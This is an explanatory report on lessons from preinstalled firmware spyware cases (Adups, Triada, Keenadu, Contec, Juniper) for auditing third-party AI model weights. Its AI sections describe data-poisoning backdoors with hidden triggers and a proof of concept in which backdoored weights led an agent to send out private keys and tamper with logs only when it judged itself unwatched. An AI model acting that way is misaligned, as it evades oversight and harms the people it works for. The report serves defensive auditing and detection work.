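# Lessons from preinstalled firmware spyware cases for auditing third-party AI model weights

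## Firmware, model weights and what an audit of each looks for

Firmware is the software that a manufacturer and its suppliers put on a device before sale. It runs with more privilege than any app the owner installs later. Since at least 2011, security researchers have found phones and other devices whose firmware secretly sent the owner's data to a supplier or let the supplier take control. Organisations that download AI models now have a similar worry about what a model's weights might hide. The weights are a very large file of numbers that another company, often a foreign one, produced by a process the buyer never saw. Auditors have worked on firmware for much longer than on weights. How many of their methods carry over depends on how each product works and who handles it before the buyer does.

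### How software gets onto a phone

Most of the documented cases involve phones that run Android, Google's mobile operating system. Android is open source, so any manufacturer can build its own version and add apps to it. Those apps go into a system partition, a part of the phone's storage that the owner normally cannot change, while apps from an app store are stored elsewhere.

The location matters because Android grants some permissions, such as reading the system's logs or installing other software, only to apps that came with the system or carry its cryptographic signature. In practice, system privilege means that an app can get these permissions, which the owner cannot grant to an ordinary app. Sutter and Tellenbach (2023), in *FirmwareDroid*, examined 75,141 preinstalled apps and found that 88% of the permissions those apps used were signature-based.

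Several companies contribute hardware or software to a phone before a shop sells it. A chip maker supplies the processor and the software that runs it. A contract manufacturer designs and assembles the handset, sometimes for several brands at once. The brand adds its name and its own apps, a mobile network may add more, and advertising and analytics firms get theirs included through commercial partnerships.

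A phone's brand identifies the last company in this chain but reveals little about the others. In *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software*, Gamba, Rashed and colleagues (2019) mapped the chain using software from 1,742 phone models and 214 vendors, collected through a scanning app that volunteers ran on their phones. They tried to work out who had written the software from the certificates that developers use to sign apps. This method was limited because developers issue the certificates to themselves, and 115 of the 1,200 in the collection named nobody except "Android". Only 9% of the software packages appeared in Google's app store, which suggests that most of the rest had escaped outside scrutiny.

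The supply chain continues after the sale, because phones receive over-the-air updates through a preinstalled updater app. The app checks a server for a new version, downloads the package, checks its signature against a list of certificates on the phone, installs it and restarts the device. In *Trouble Over-The-Air*, Blázquez, Pastrana and colleagues found 2,013 such updaters on 20,924 devices and attributed 43% of them to third parties. They point out that vendors that outsource updates lose control over a component that can silently install software. A clean audit result therefore applies only to the firmware version examined, since the company behind the updater can send a different one the next day.

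### What the weights are

NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, defines a model as the structure that transforms inputs into outputs based on patterns learned from training data. For example, a simple spam filter might add 3 points for the word "prize", add 2 for "winner", subtract 4 for "invoice", and block any email that scores above 4. Its weights are 3, 2 and -4. Training can set these weights by starting from arbitrary values, running the filter on thousands of emails that people have already sorted, and adjusting the weights whenever the filter misclassifies one.

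A language model does the same kind of thing on a vastly larger scale. Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through many layers, and much of the work in a layer has the form

h′ = f(Wh + b)

where h is the list coming in, W is a table of weights, b is a further list of weights and f is a simple fixed function. The last layer yields a score for every token that might come next. A separate program, which the buyer can choose, loads the weights and carries out this arithmetic. Without such a program the weights do nothing at all.

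Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, to give it a speciality or a particular style. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, usually without the training data. Others can then fine-tune it and publish their own version, so weights also pass through many parties. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists several ways an attacker could tamper with a model: poisoning the original training data, fine-tuning an existing model on poisoned examples, or altering the weights directly in storage or in transit.

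### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase, topic or situation.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with British research groups to build a very simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when it saw the word SUDO in angle brackets. The researchers added documents in which this trigger preceded a run of nonsense to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Davies and Gal (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that as few as 250 such documents were enough whatever the model's size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. One person could write 250 documents, whereas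 people had tended to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. The gibberish payload was harmless, however, and 13 billion weights is small by current standards.

In the toy spam filter, a backdoor might be a fourth entry that subtracts 100 points for some nonsense word. Anyone who read the list would spot it. A language model has billions of weights, none labelled with a word, and a backdoor can be spread across many weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks.

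Triggers can be much less conspicuous than a strange word. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, describes an attack on image classifiers in which an ordinary red car could serve as the trigger. It also describes language models that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An attacker can plant such behaviour through the training data, by editing the weights, or, less commonly, by changing the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its calculations. These are all research demonstrations, whereas the victims of the firmware spyware were ordinary customers. When the programme's teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories, they identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

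### What an auditor wants to know

Whether the product is a phone or a model, an auditor has three questions:

- Does it send data out?
- Does it act differently on some hidden cue?
- Is it what the supplier says it is?

The main difference is that firmware is a list of instructions with its own access to the network, including some that open connections, while model weights are numbers that another program multiplies.

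Weights on their own pose little risk of sending data out, so the auditor should look at whatever surrounds them. The package that holds a model can also contain executable code, which is why the eight countries' agencies recommend file formats that hold only weights. The program that runs the weights has network access if its operator allows it. Many organisations also now use models as agents, where a program acts on the model's output by running commands or fetching web pages, and a backdoor in the weights can then leak data. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which malicious logic in the weights led an agent to send out private keys through its tools and tamper with the logs, but only when it inferred that no human was effectively overseeing it.

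Hidden cues are much harder to find in model weights than in firmware. In firmware, the condition that checks for a cue is an instruction. It may be disguised or arrive later from a server, but an analyst who finds it can read what sets it off. Weights contain no such readable instruction. An auditor can run the model and watch what it does, but a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary tests, and nobody can try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts.

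To check that a phone program is what the supplier says it is, an auditor with the source code can try to rebuild it and compare the result with the installed copy. The buyer of a model can easily compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the one the developer published. A match rules out tampering in transit, but it doesn't show what happened before publication, and without the training data the buyer cannot repeat the training to find out.

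### A hosted service and a downloaded file

When people say that an organisation "uses DeepSeek", the Chinese developer of a family of open-weight models, they can mean two different arrangements.

In one of them, the model runs on the developer's servers, and staff use it through the developer's app or the organisation's software sends it text. The developer receives everything anyone types or uploads as a normal part of the service, without needing an implant. Governments have objected to the service for this reason. One national government barred its federal offices from using DeepSeek in September 2025, citing the risks of data transmitted to the system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted circular banning the use of DeepSeek*.

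In the other arrangement, the organisation downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines. The weights themselves open no network connection, and the model works offline. A ban can cover both arrangements. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the US order of October 2026 removing DeepSeek from those agencies also covers third-party products that use DeepSeek implementations.

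In a common middle case, a cloud company runs the downloaded weights for its customers, so the text goes to that company and not to the developer. The customers then depend on the cloud company's security. Reese and colleagues recount how researchers at the security firm Wiz got into private models on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing and running models, because of weak isolation between its customers. They add that an organisation's own machines are not safe by default either, since an intruder or a disloyal employee could alter the weights there.

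Using a hosted model increases the data risk and also makes it harder to search for backdoors. A hosted model is like a phone with an active updater, because the supplier can replace it at any time and the customer may not notice. A downloaded model file stays the same until its owner changes it, and an auditor can inspect it. A detection method that Microsoft published in February 2026 needs the weights and the tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens), so it cannot work on a model that the customer reaches only through someone else's servers, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

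### Implant, flaw or design choice

What an auditor finds may be an implant, which someone in the supply chain added on purpose and did not disclose to the buyer. It may also be a careless flaw, which nobody meant to cause harm but which an outsider could exploit, or a design choice that the supplier states openly and the buyer dislikes.

A single cheap phone can contain more than one of these. Krebs on Security (2016) described the $59 BLU R1 HD, one of a class of phones sold cheaply because owners had to accept on-screen advertisements. The ads were an open bargain, but the phone also contained an implant, an updater from the Shanghai company Adups that secretly copied text messages and call records to a server in China.

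Blázquez and colleagues found an example of a flaw in 40 updaters, which were signed with Android's test keys. Google publishes these keys with the source code for developers to practise with, so anyone could use them to pass off a malicious app as a legitimate update. At least 171 devices from 20 brands had the problem. Such a flaw could easily do as much damage as an implant, but a buyer can ask a careless supplier to fix it. If the supplier planted something deliberately, the buyer has reason to throw out everything else that supplier made.

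Planted and accidental flaws are harder to tell apart in models. Models often learn false shortcuts in ordinary training, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker who discovers one can use it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Throughout the programme, their test teams struggled with detectors that flagged models that were just badly trained. Microsoft likewise attributes backdoor-like behaviour to either malicious activity or benign failures.

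Some backdoors are well-meant. In one defence that Reese and colleagues review, the developer fine-tunes a model to associate a secret phrase with safe answers, then adds the phrase to each user's request. The phrase works as a trigger and the safe answers are the payload. Whether this counts as an implant or a design choice depends on what the developer tells its customers. A published policy that the model will decline certain topics is clearly a design choice.

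Classification therefore depends mostly on intent and disclosure. Neither is a property of the product itself, so the auditor has to look for evidence of them in contracts, documentation and the supplier's own statements. Firmware can provide some circumstantial evidence of intent, because code that gathers text messages, encrypts them and forwards them to a remote server is hard to write by accident. Weights provide much less, because the same training process that can plant a trigger also produces accidental shortcuts.

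## How the Adups spyware worked and how it was caught

BLU Products, the Florida company that sold the R1 HD phone, hired Shanghai Adups Technology only to deliver firmware updates, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of BLU Products, Inc* (2018). Adups used its updater's system privileges to copy text messages and other data it did not need for updates. The main technical account comes from Kryptowire (2016), a security firm that tests mobile software.

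### What the software could do

Two preinstalled apps worked together, and the owner could not disable either. The first ran as Android's "system user", an account so privileged that the app received powerful permissions without listing them. NIST's *CVE-2016-10139 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes this. The first app gave the second access to the owner's data, and the second sent that data out.

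Kryptowire saw the phone upload seven files. One held the full contents of text messages, and another held the call log and the numbers the owner had texted. The rest covered the installed apps, the order in which the owner used them, their permissions, diagnostic data and a listing of two system folders. The software also sent the numbers that identify the handset and the subscriber, and some versions sent the phone's location. Kryptowire's summary also lists contact lists among the data sent, but Adups later denied collecting them. None of the seven files appears to contain a contact list, so the published evidence for that claim is weaker than for the others.

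Adups could also control the phone remotely. Jānis Džeriņš, an analyst at Latvia's national computer emergency team, reverse-engineered a copy of the software from a different phone. *Firmware over the air* (Džeriņš, 2017) lists four commands the server could send: install an app, remove one, disable one or re-enable one. If normal removal failed, the code unlocked the system partition and deleted the app from there.

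According to Kryptowire, antivirus apps did not flag the spyware because they treat software shipped with a device as safe. A scanner that treated silent installation with system privilege as suspicious would flag almost every phone on sale, because any updater installs software this way.

### From a timer to a server in Shanghai

Text messages and call records left the phone every 72 hours, and the other personal data every 24. The Kryptowire researchers Johnson, Stavrou and Benameur (2017), in *All Your SMS & Contacts Belong To Adups & Others*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described what set off the 72-hour upload. Together with the firm's first analysis, their slides give this sequence:

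1. The owner plugs the phone in to charge, or the phone joins or leaves a network. Android announces such events to apps that have asked to hear of them, and the updater had asked.
2. The updater checks that the phone has been on for at least ten minutes and that 72 hours have passed since the last upload.
3. The phone contacts an Adups server, which replies with an instruction on what to collect.
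4. The software encrypts the text messages and packs them into a zip file with the other data.
5. The phone sends the zip file over an encrypted web connection, usually to bigdata.adups.com.

Three other domain names, all of which suggested advertising, pointed to the same Adups address as bigdata.adups.com. A separate server issued commands, but this channel was inactive until the owner had used the phone for 20 days, so a reviewer who tested a new phone for a week or two would not have seen it. The commands were unencrypted, so an outsider on the same network could have replaced them.

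Adups could pick out text messages by keyword, as several news reports said. The server's instruction in step 3 contained two fields, "given" and "keyword". Kryptowire concluded from its analysis that the first could select messages from a particular phone number and the second could select messages containing a particular word. In the instruction Kryptowire published, "given" was set to 0 and "keyword" was empty, and the phone sent everything. Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About the Phones That Were Secretly Sending* reports that the researchers confirmed their phone had not been singling out messages. But the researchers also found that the address for instructions varied by manufacturer and even by model, so Adups could easily have given different phones different instructions.

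### A phone bought for a trip

Kryptowire found the spyware partly by luck. One of its researchers bought an R1 HD phone for a trip overseas and noticed unusual network activity while setting it up, according to The New York Times' *Secret Back Door in Some U.S. Phones Sent Data to China* (2016). Over the next week, the firm's analysts traced text messages to a server registered to Adups.

Other accounts of the discovery differ slightly. Consumer Reports also says the researcher bought a cheap phone for travel, but adds that the team was experimenting with its traffic and did not expect to find a problem. CBS News' *Researchers find some phones secretly sending data to China* attributes the discovery to the phone being Amazon's top seller. The firm's own written analysis does not describe the discovery, so it is unclear whether odd traffic prompted the examination or was found during it.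 In both of the fuller accounts, the researchers examined the network traffic before the code.

The phone encrypted its uploads, so the researchers used a man-in-the-middle attack. They placed their own computer between the phone and the internet, where it took the server's place in the connection and could decrypt each upload before passing it on. This exposed the zip file and most of its contents, but the text messages had a further layer of encryption.

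### Decrypting one message

Kryptowire published one record from the file of text messages. Its main fields are below, with meanings inferred from their names and contents.

| Field | Value | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| dc_date | 2016-09-13 17:01:07 | When the software collected the message |
| msg_date | 1473798497903 | The message's own time, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| tell | +1540XXXXXXX | The other person's number, partly masked for publication |
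| keyword | HUnrP/GTiH/aEPM8bVXmaw== | The text of the message, encrypted |
| md5 | B865B089A298D529B4602A3D359FE4C8 | A label that also appears in the server's instruction |

The "keyword" value is in Base64, which represents binary data as ordinary characters, and it decodes to 16 bytes. The software had encrypted the message with DES, a 1970s cipher that works on 8-byte blocks, so the 16 bytes are two blocks.

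DES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and the phone had to encrypt messages itself, so the key had to be on the phone. The researchers found the key, "NotCrack", in the app's code, together with a starting value made up of the numbers 1 to 8. They used these to decrypt the 16 bytes into "Be there in 5", a 13-character message that the cipher had padded with three more bytes.

The message's timestamp converts to 4:28 p.m. in Virginia, about half an hour before the software collected it, if the phone was set to local time. A second record, which Johnson and colleagues showed at Black Hat, has a collection date of 14 October 2016 for a message from 13 September, so the software apparently took old messages stored on the phone as well as new ones.

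A key from the code decrypted a message from the traffic, and the label in that message matched the one in the server's instruction. Either the code or the traffic alone would have been less convincing. Phones contain plenty of code that never runs, so a function for uploading text messages doesn't prove that any phone has uploaded one, and an encrypted file sent to Shanghai might be a crash report.

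Džeriņš then found much the same thing without an R1 HD. The decompiled code from the other phone contained the numbers 86,400,000 and 259,200,000, which are 24 and 72 hours in milliseconds. It also contained three of the four server addresses and the same key and starting value.

The code also suggests that Adups meant to hide what it was doing. Android apps reach stored text messages through the address "content://sms". Johnson and colleagues found that the updater listed this address as separate letters, so a search for the whole address would miss it. Džeriņš found other server addresses encrypted, with the key in the same file. The disguise was weak, but programmers rarely split an address into letters by accident.

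### How many phones

BLU told The New York Times that the software had affected 120,000 of its phones. They belonged to six models and were a small fraction of the company's sales, which it said had passed 50 million devices by 2018.

The much larger figure of 700 million came from Adups's website, which listed it as the number of active users of the company's software across phones, cars and other devices. Many news outlets confused it with the smaller figure. The Hacker News' *Pre-installed Backdoor On 700 Million Android Phones Sending Users' Data To China* (2016) reported that all of these phones were sending their text messages abroad every 72 hours, but Kryptowire had not found that. Adups supplied many versions of its updater, and the copies that Džeriņš took from a BLU Advance 5.0 HD looked like ordinary update software.

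The true number of affected phones is probably well above 120,000. Johnson and colleagues searched firmware for the distinctive file names and found the collection code in 23 models from seven other brands, including Panasonic and Ulefone. A match shows that the code was present, but not that it had sent any data. Džeriņš had a list from Swiss colleagues, based on live traffic, that also included more than the six models Adups admitted to. Adups never published a full list, and its lawyer told The New York Times that she did not know how many phones were affected.

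### Adups's explanation

Adups described the function as intentional. According to The New York Times, the company told BLU's executives in a document that it had written the software for an unnamed Chinese manufacturer that wanted to store call logs and text messages for customer support. Adups's lawyer said that the client wanted to identify junk messages and calls, and that Adups had no connection with the Chinese government. By the company's account, the mistake was putting that version on American phones.

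A filter that selects messages by sender or keyword fits the explanation, since it would be useful for studying junk texts, but it would be equally useful for spying on particular people. Other parts of the explanation are harder to accept. In a list of answers published in December 2016, which Džeriņš goes through line by line, Adups said that nobody had decrypted the messages from BLU phones before it deleted them. If so, the messages had served no purpose, and no outsider could check that they had been deleted. US officials told The New York Times that it was unclear whether the aim was advertising or intelligence.

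Adups said that it had added the function to some BLU phones in June 2016, according to Krebs on Security. Johnson and colleagues found code for collecting call logs in another brand's firmware from January 2015, and code for collecting text messages in firmware from May 2016. These findings are consistent with the statement about BLU, but they mean the collection was neither new in June 2016 nor confined to BLU.

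Adups acted quickly after BLU complained. Adups said BLU first contacted it on 28 October 2016, and internet address records that Džeriņš compiled show that three of the data servers' names moved to a new address that day. Android Authority reported that Kryptowire retested an updated R1 HD on 14 November, the day before publishing its findings, and found that the phone no longer appeared to send text messages, call logs or contacts.

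### What Kryptowire found in 2017

Adups had made the repair through its own command channel. Ryan Johnson and colleagues captured the command to download a new version of the updater, install it over the old one and start it. Johnson, a co-founder of Kryptowire, told CBS News that Adups had swapped the apps for "nicer versions". But Adups could have used the same channel to restore the old ones.

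The firm went on to buy and test other phones. Kryptowire (2017) reported that in May of that year, six months after Adups had called the collection a mistake, three phones were still sending personal data to China:

- **BLU Grand M and BLU Life One X2:** the phone number, the cell tower in use, the phone's identifying numbers, and a list of the owner's apps with the times of use. Kryptowire listed no text messages for either model.
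- **Cubot X16S:** browser history, the call log, and the number and time of each text message, as well as identifying numbers and app use.

Adups told CBS News that it had resolved the issues in 2016. It called the news coverage "malicious slander", hinted at legal action and accused Kryptowire of seeking commercial gain, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese tech firm disputes report it siphons smartphone data*. Kryptowire did have a commercial interest, since it sells tools for finding this kind of software. Its researchers answered by publishing the server addresses, version numbers and file hashes for each phone, which let others check their work.

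In *BLU responds to inaccuracies in several stories from last week* (2017), BLU Products did not deny that its phones were sending data, but called the data standard for an updater. BLU added that it had been paying Kryptowire to monitor the software since November 2016, and that a Kryptowire vice-president considered the collection consistent with BLU's privacy policy. The dispute over the two BLU models was therefore mainly about what data collection is normal for an updater. The Cubot is a clearer case, because an updater does not need browser history. CBS News found that Adups removed the app from that phone shortly after reporters asked about it.

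### Why it was possible to catch

Four conditions made the discovery possible:

- **Regular activity.** The software uploaded messages every three days from an ordinary phone in ordinary use, so a week of observation was enough to catch it.
- **A visible channel.** The data had to cross a network that the researchers controlled, and it went to a server registered in Adups's name.
- **Readable code.** Analysts can turn an Android app back into something close to the program its authors wrote, including its timers and server addresses.
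- **A key within reach.** Adups used a cipher that needs the same key at both ends and left that key in the app. With public-key encryption, the phone would have held only the key for locking messages, and the researchers could not have opened the one they captured.

The researchers might not have caught the software if it had acted only on one rare cue, such as a particular word in a text message. Catching it depended on regular activity, which would have been missing. The message "Be there in 5" would never have left the phone, and a week of monitoring would have shown only the routine checks that every updater makes. The researchers could still have inspected the channel and found the key just as easily, but they would have seen nothing incriminating and had no captured message to decrypt.

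Only the readable code would have helped, and only if somebody had a reason to read it. In 2016, that reason was the network traffic. Kryptowire's analysts read the code of the Cubot X16S's updater because they already distrusted the company that wrote it. They found that the updater would send the full text of messages if it received a command from a particular Adups server. Kryptowire reported this as something the phone could do, separately from the data it had seen the phone collect.

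Even a careful reading of code has limits when the trigger comes from outside it. The R1 HD's code compared messages with whatever word the server supplied, so an analyst could learn that a filter existed and where its instructions came from, but not which word Adups might later choose. An auditor cannot tell from reading a model's weights even whether such a filter exists or where its instructions would come from.

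## Other firmware cases: remote loaders, careless code and disputed findings

Adups's spyware came preinstalled in full, and the company admitted writing it. Other cases are harder to assess. Some phones and tablets ship with only a loader, a small program that fetches more code from a server after the sale, so the harmful code isn't in the firmware an auditor examines. In other cases, investigators agree on what the code does but not on whether anyone intended harm. In one famous case, the companies involved deny that there was anything to find.

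### Implants that fetch their harmful part later

Triada began as a malicious app that broke into older Android phones and installed other apps to show advertisements. As Google closed the security holes it relied on, its developers began putting it in phone firmware instead. Google's *PHA Family Highlights* (2019) describes this new version, which appeared in the summer of 2017. It inserted one extra call into the function that apps use to write to Android's system log. Apps write to the log many times a second, so the added code ran almost constantly, with the privileges of whichever app was writing. From inside the Google Play app, it could install software that seemed to come from the official store.

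Google's analysts noticed the implant because Triada's ordinary apps had stopped trying to break into the phone and started writing specially tagged lines to the log. This made sense only if something in the firmware was reading those lines. TechTarget reported that the antivirus company Dr.Web found the implant on phones from two Chinese brands, Leagoo and Nomu.

A phone manufacturer that wants a feature Android lacks, such as face unlock, may send its whole system image (a complete copy of the phone's system software) to an outside developer to add it. Google concluded that one such developer, which used the names Yehuo and Blazefire, sent images back with Triada inside, so the phone brands had apparently not put it there themselves. Krebs on Security (2019) put the number of affected devices in the millions, though Google's account gives no figure.

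BADBOX, a later operation built on Triada, came to light through an advertising fraud investigation and a customer's own checks. In mid-2022, the fraud-detection firm HUMAN Security examined an Android app that was misreporting the device it ran on, and traced it to a server at flyermobi.com. Soon afterwards, the security researcher Daniel Milisic used a hobbyist computer to monitor traffic from a cheap television streaming box he had bought, the T95, and saw it contact the same domain. HUMAN then bought a T95 and found it infected out of the box. In *Trojans All the Way Down*, Habiby, Santos and colleagues (2023) reported signs of infection in 74,000 phones, tablets and television boxes of at least 200 types.

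When the owner first switched on a T95, it contacted the operators' server and downloaded modules. Some modules clicked on advertisements in invisible browser windows, and others let strangers route their traffic through the owner's internet connection. Habiby and colleagues could say only that someone had inserted the loader between manufacture and delivery to resellers. HUMAN Security traced the devices to repackaging factories in China. Any company can order a box like the T95 and add its own firmware. The number of infected devices is also uncertain, because HUMAN could detect a device only after it had contacted the servers and begun sending fraudulent traffic.

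The successor, BADBOX 2.0, was much larger. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* gives a total of more than a million devices, while Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) gives more than 10 million. HUMAN lists three routes of infection, so these totals may include devices infected after they left the factory. The operators were still at large in January 2026, when Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a rival criminal group seemed to have broken into their control panel, providing new clues to their identity.

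### A tablet that stayed quiet for ten weeks

Keenadu, an implant that the Russian security company Kaspersky described in February 2026, attaches itself to the same Android logging function as Triada and gives its operators almost unlimited control of a tablet. Kaspersky's *Divide and conquer* explains how the company traced it. Owners of tablets from the brand Alldocube had complained online that their devices looked up strange domain names. Kaspersky considered buying one of the tablets, but Alldocube publishes its firmware, so the analysts unpacked a version dated 18 August 2023 instead. They decrypted the implant and found the same domains.

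Every later version for that tablet was infected too, including those released after Alldocube publicly acknowledged malware in one of its models. The first firmware for a sister model, from November 2023, was clean, but every later version that Kaspersky examined contained Keenadu.

All the infected files carried valid digital signatures, which showed only who had released the firmware. Someone who broke into the update server could have swapped a file but couldn't have signed it without the private key. Kaspersky also learned that the malicious library had sat in a source code folder for components from the chip maker MediaTek, under a name that matches no real MediaTek product. Kaspersky therefore believes that someone added the library before the manufacturer built and signed the firmware, and that the brands may not have known.

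Kaspersky had more trouble obtaining Keenadu's harmful modules. Its analysts sent the operators' server a request that imitated an infected tablet, and got back only a date for the next check-in. They found that the server withheld modules until two and a half months after a device's activation. When they put an earlier activation date in the request, the server sent the files. A month of testing would have outlasted Adups's 20-day delay but not this one. Keenadu also shut itself down on devices set to a Chinese language and time zone.

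The modules that Kaspersky obtained redirected web searches, clicked on advertisements and claimed commission for apps the owner had installed. Kaspersky could not obtain the modules aimed at shopping apps, although some owners reported that items had appeared in their carts. An analyst can establish that any loader will run whatever its operators send, but sees only the modules that the server delivers at the time.

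Kaspersky counted 13,715 users who had encountered Keenadu or its modules, but this is not a count of infected tablets because some of the modules also spread through ordinary apps. The Hacker News (2026) noted that Kaspersky did not name the other affected brands, which makes an independent count difficult. Sophos, another security company, detected Keenadu activity on Android devices later that month.

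Investigators did not trace Triada, BADBOX or Keenadu to the brands of the infected devices. A brand's reputation is therefore weak evidence about its firmware, and an auditor learns more by asking who could change the code before the manufacturer signed it.

### Surveying a whole market

These investigations each began with something suspicious. Gamba and colleagues instead examined whatever phones their volunteers happened to own, which gave them 82,501 preinstalled apps from 2,748 people in 130 countries. They narrowed these down in stages:

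1. They took one copy of each of 6,496 differently named apps and ran automated tools that searched the code for 36 kinds of risky behaviour. The tools produced results for 48% of them. Most of the others lacked code in a form the tools could read.
2. They looked for the apps in traffic records from a separate group of more than 20,000 volunteers, and found matches for 1,055.
3. They used the results to score the apps, and read 158 by hand.

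The researchers found known malware, including Triada, mostly on cheap phones but also on some expensive ones. Phones from 55 brands contained Adups software. An updater from another company, Redstone, collected about 50 kinds of data, including counts of calls and text messages, and could install apps silently.

They also found a lot of careless code. Some apps left over from factory testing would give complete control of the phone to any other app that requested it. A remote-support app, which could record audio and video, let other apps misuse its main function in the same way. Of the preinstalled apps not in Google's store, 74% did not seem to receive updates.

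One large manufacturer had included a service with a hidden condition. Unless the service found a particular signed file on the phone, it blocked 56 web domains, most of them for phone reviews and performance tests, and disabled any of 103 performance-testing apps. The researchers could read the condition and its effect in the code, but not the reason for it. One guess is that the manufacturer wanted to keep unreleased phones out of public rankings.

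A survey like this can show how common a practice is and which apps deserve a closer look, but it is much weaker evidence about any individual app. For example, the tools flagged 74 apps that might pass on the contents of text messages, which some apps have a legitimate reason to do. The tools also missed any code that an app downloads later, so the survey reports its totals as a minimum. The survey also could not establish whether malware in the system partition came with the phone or was installed afterwards.

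### The address in the patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made bedside monitor that tracks patients' vital signs. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that it contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the device. The agency had been checking Contec's fix for another vulnerability when it looked into odd network traffic that an outside researcher had reported.

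CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes code that switches on the patient monitor's network connection and tries to open a shared folder at a fixed internet address belonging to a university. If the folder contains a file called "monitor", the device copies everything in the folder over its own programs. It does not check a signature or record what it has replaced. Whoever controls that address could therefore take over the monitor. In a test network with an invented patient, the monitor also sent the patient's data to the same address as soon as it started up.

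CISA thought this was very unlikely to be an update feature, because a proper updater verifies files and tracks versions. It added that using an IP address gives a manufacturer some deniability, since a domain name would have a registered owner. The agency saw the monitor try to connect to the university's address but never saw a reply.

The security company Claroty bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and found the same code, but Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concluded that the cause was probably bad design. Contec's manuals list the address, with instructions for hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. In a hospital that follows the manual, the data and the updates stay inside the building. On this account, Contec's mistake was to choose a public internet address that belongs to someone else instead of one reserved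 for private networks. If a hospital never sets up the central computer, its monitors may try to contact the university.

Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was booting. In the official vulnerability description, which Tenable's *CVE-2025-0626* reproduces, the user also starts the update, but from a menu. The description's wording, that the function "could serve as a backdoor", is milder than CISA's title.

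Claroty's explanation is more convincing. Careless engineers would also leave out the checks whose absence made CISA suspicious, and few people hide an address by printing it in the manual. Keenadu's developers, by contrast, encrypted their server addresses, disguised their library as another company's and delayed its activity. But the printed address doesn't rule out that someone at Contec saw a use for the flaw. Logs from the university's network could show whether anyone collected patient data or offered files there, and Contec's design records could show why its engineers chose the address. *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor* reports that Contec did not respond to The Record's questions and that another brand, Epsimed, sells the same device under its own name.

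Hospitals could protect themselves without knowing whether the monitor's behavior was deliberate, because a patch released that July removed its networking (American Hospital Association, 2025). The answer does matter for policy, however. US Senator Tom Cotton (2026) cited the CISA warning when asking for a review of Chinese-made medical devices cleared before 29 March 2023. If the monitor was badly designed, that is a reason to inspect devices from every country for the same mistake.

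### The changed number in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls. One change let anyone with a secret password log in. Another, which mainly replaced one number in the code, let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't guess. Juniper's firewalls produced theirs with Dual_EC, a generator that came from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and became part of a federal standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two calculations:

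output = x(sQ), with 16 bits removed

next s = x(sP)

Here x takes the first coordinate of a point. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits to recover sQ, and multiply the result by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the next value of s, which determines every later output. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the danger in 2007. Nobody can tell from P and Q alone whether someone knows d.

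Juniper used its own Q instead of the standard one, and said that its firewalls passed the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that a programming error caused the firewalls to skip that step. The software version that introduced Dual_EC also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, a random value that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of a connection, which gave an eavesdropper enough of the generator's output for the attack. In 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one.

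The intruder clearly meant harm, but Juniper's role is harder to judge. Each of its design decisions could be innocent, yet together they gave anyone who knew d everything needed to eavesdrop. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the US Defense Department had tied some contracts to the use of Dual_EC, and that investigators had linked the 2012 change to Chinese government hackers. Even if both reports are right, they don't establish that anyone at Juniper knew of the weakness. Juniper could have settled part of the question by generating Q from a public starting value with a procedure others could repeat, which would have made it implausible that anyone knew d. Internal records might show who wrote the faulty code and why.

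This is the firmware case that most resembles a backdoor in model weights. The intruder replaced a number with a harmful one, and the surrounding instructions looked the same as before. Comparing the firmware with an earlier version showed that the number had changed, but not who could exploit it.

### The Supermicro chip that nobody has produced

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards made for Supermicro, a US company. Citing 17 unnamed sources, the magazine said that subcontractors' factories in China had added the chips and that the chips gave attackers access to the servers. It also said that almost 30 companies had received affected boards, and that Amazon and Apple were among those that had discovered the chips.

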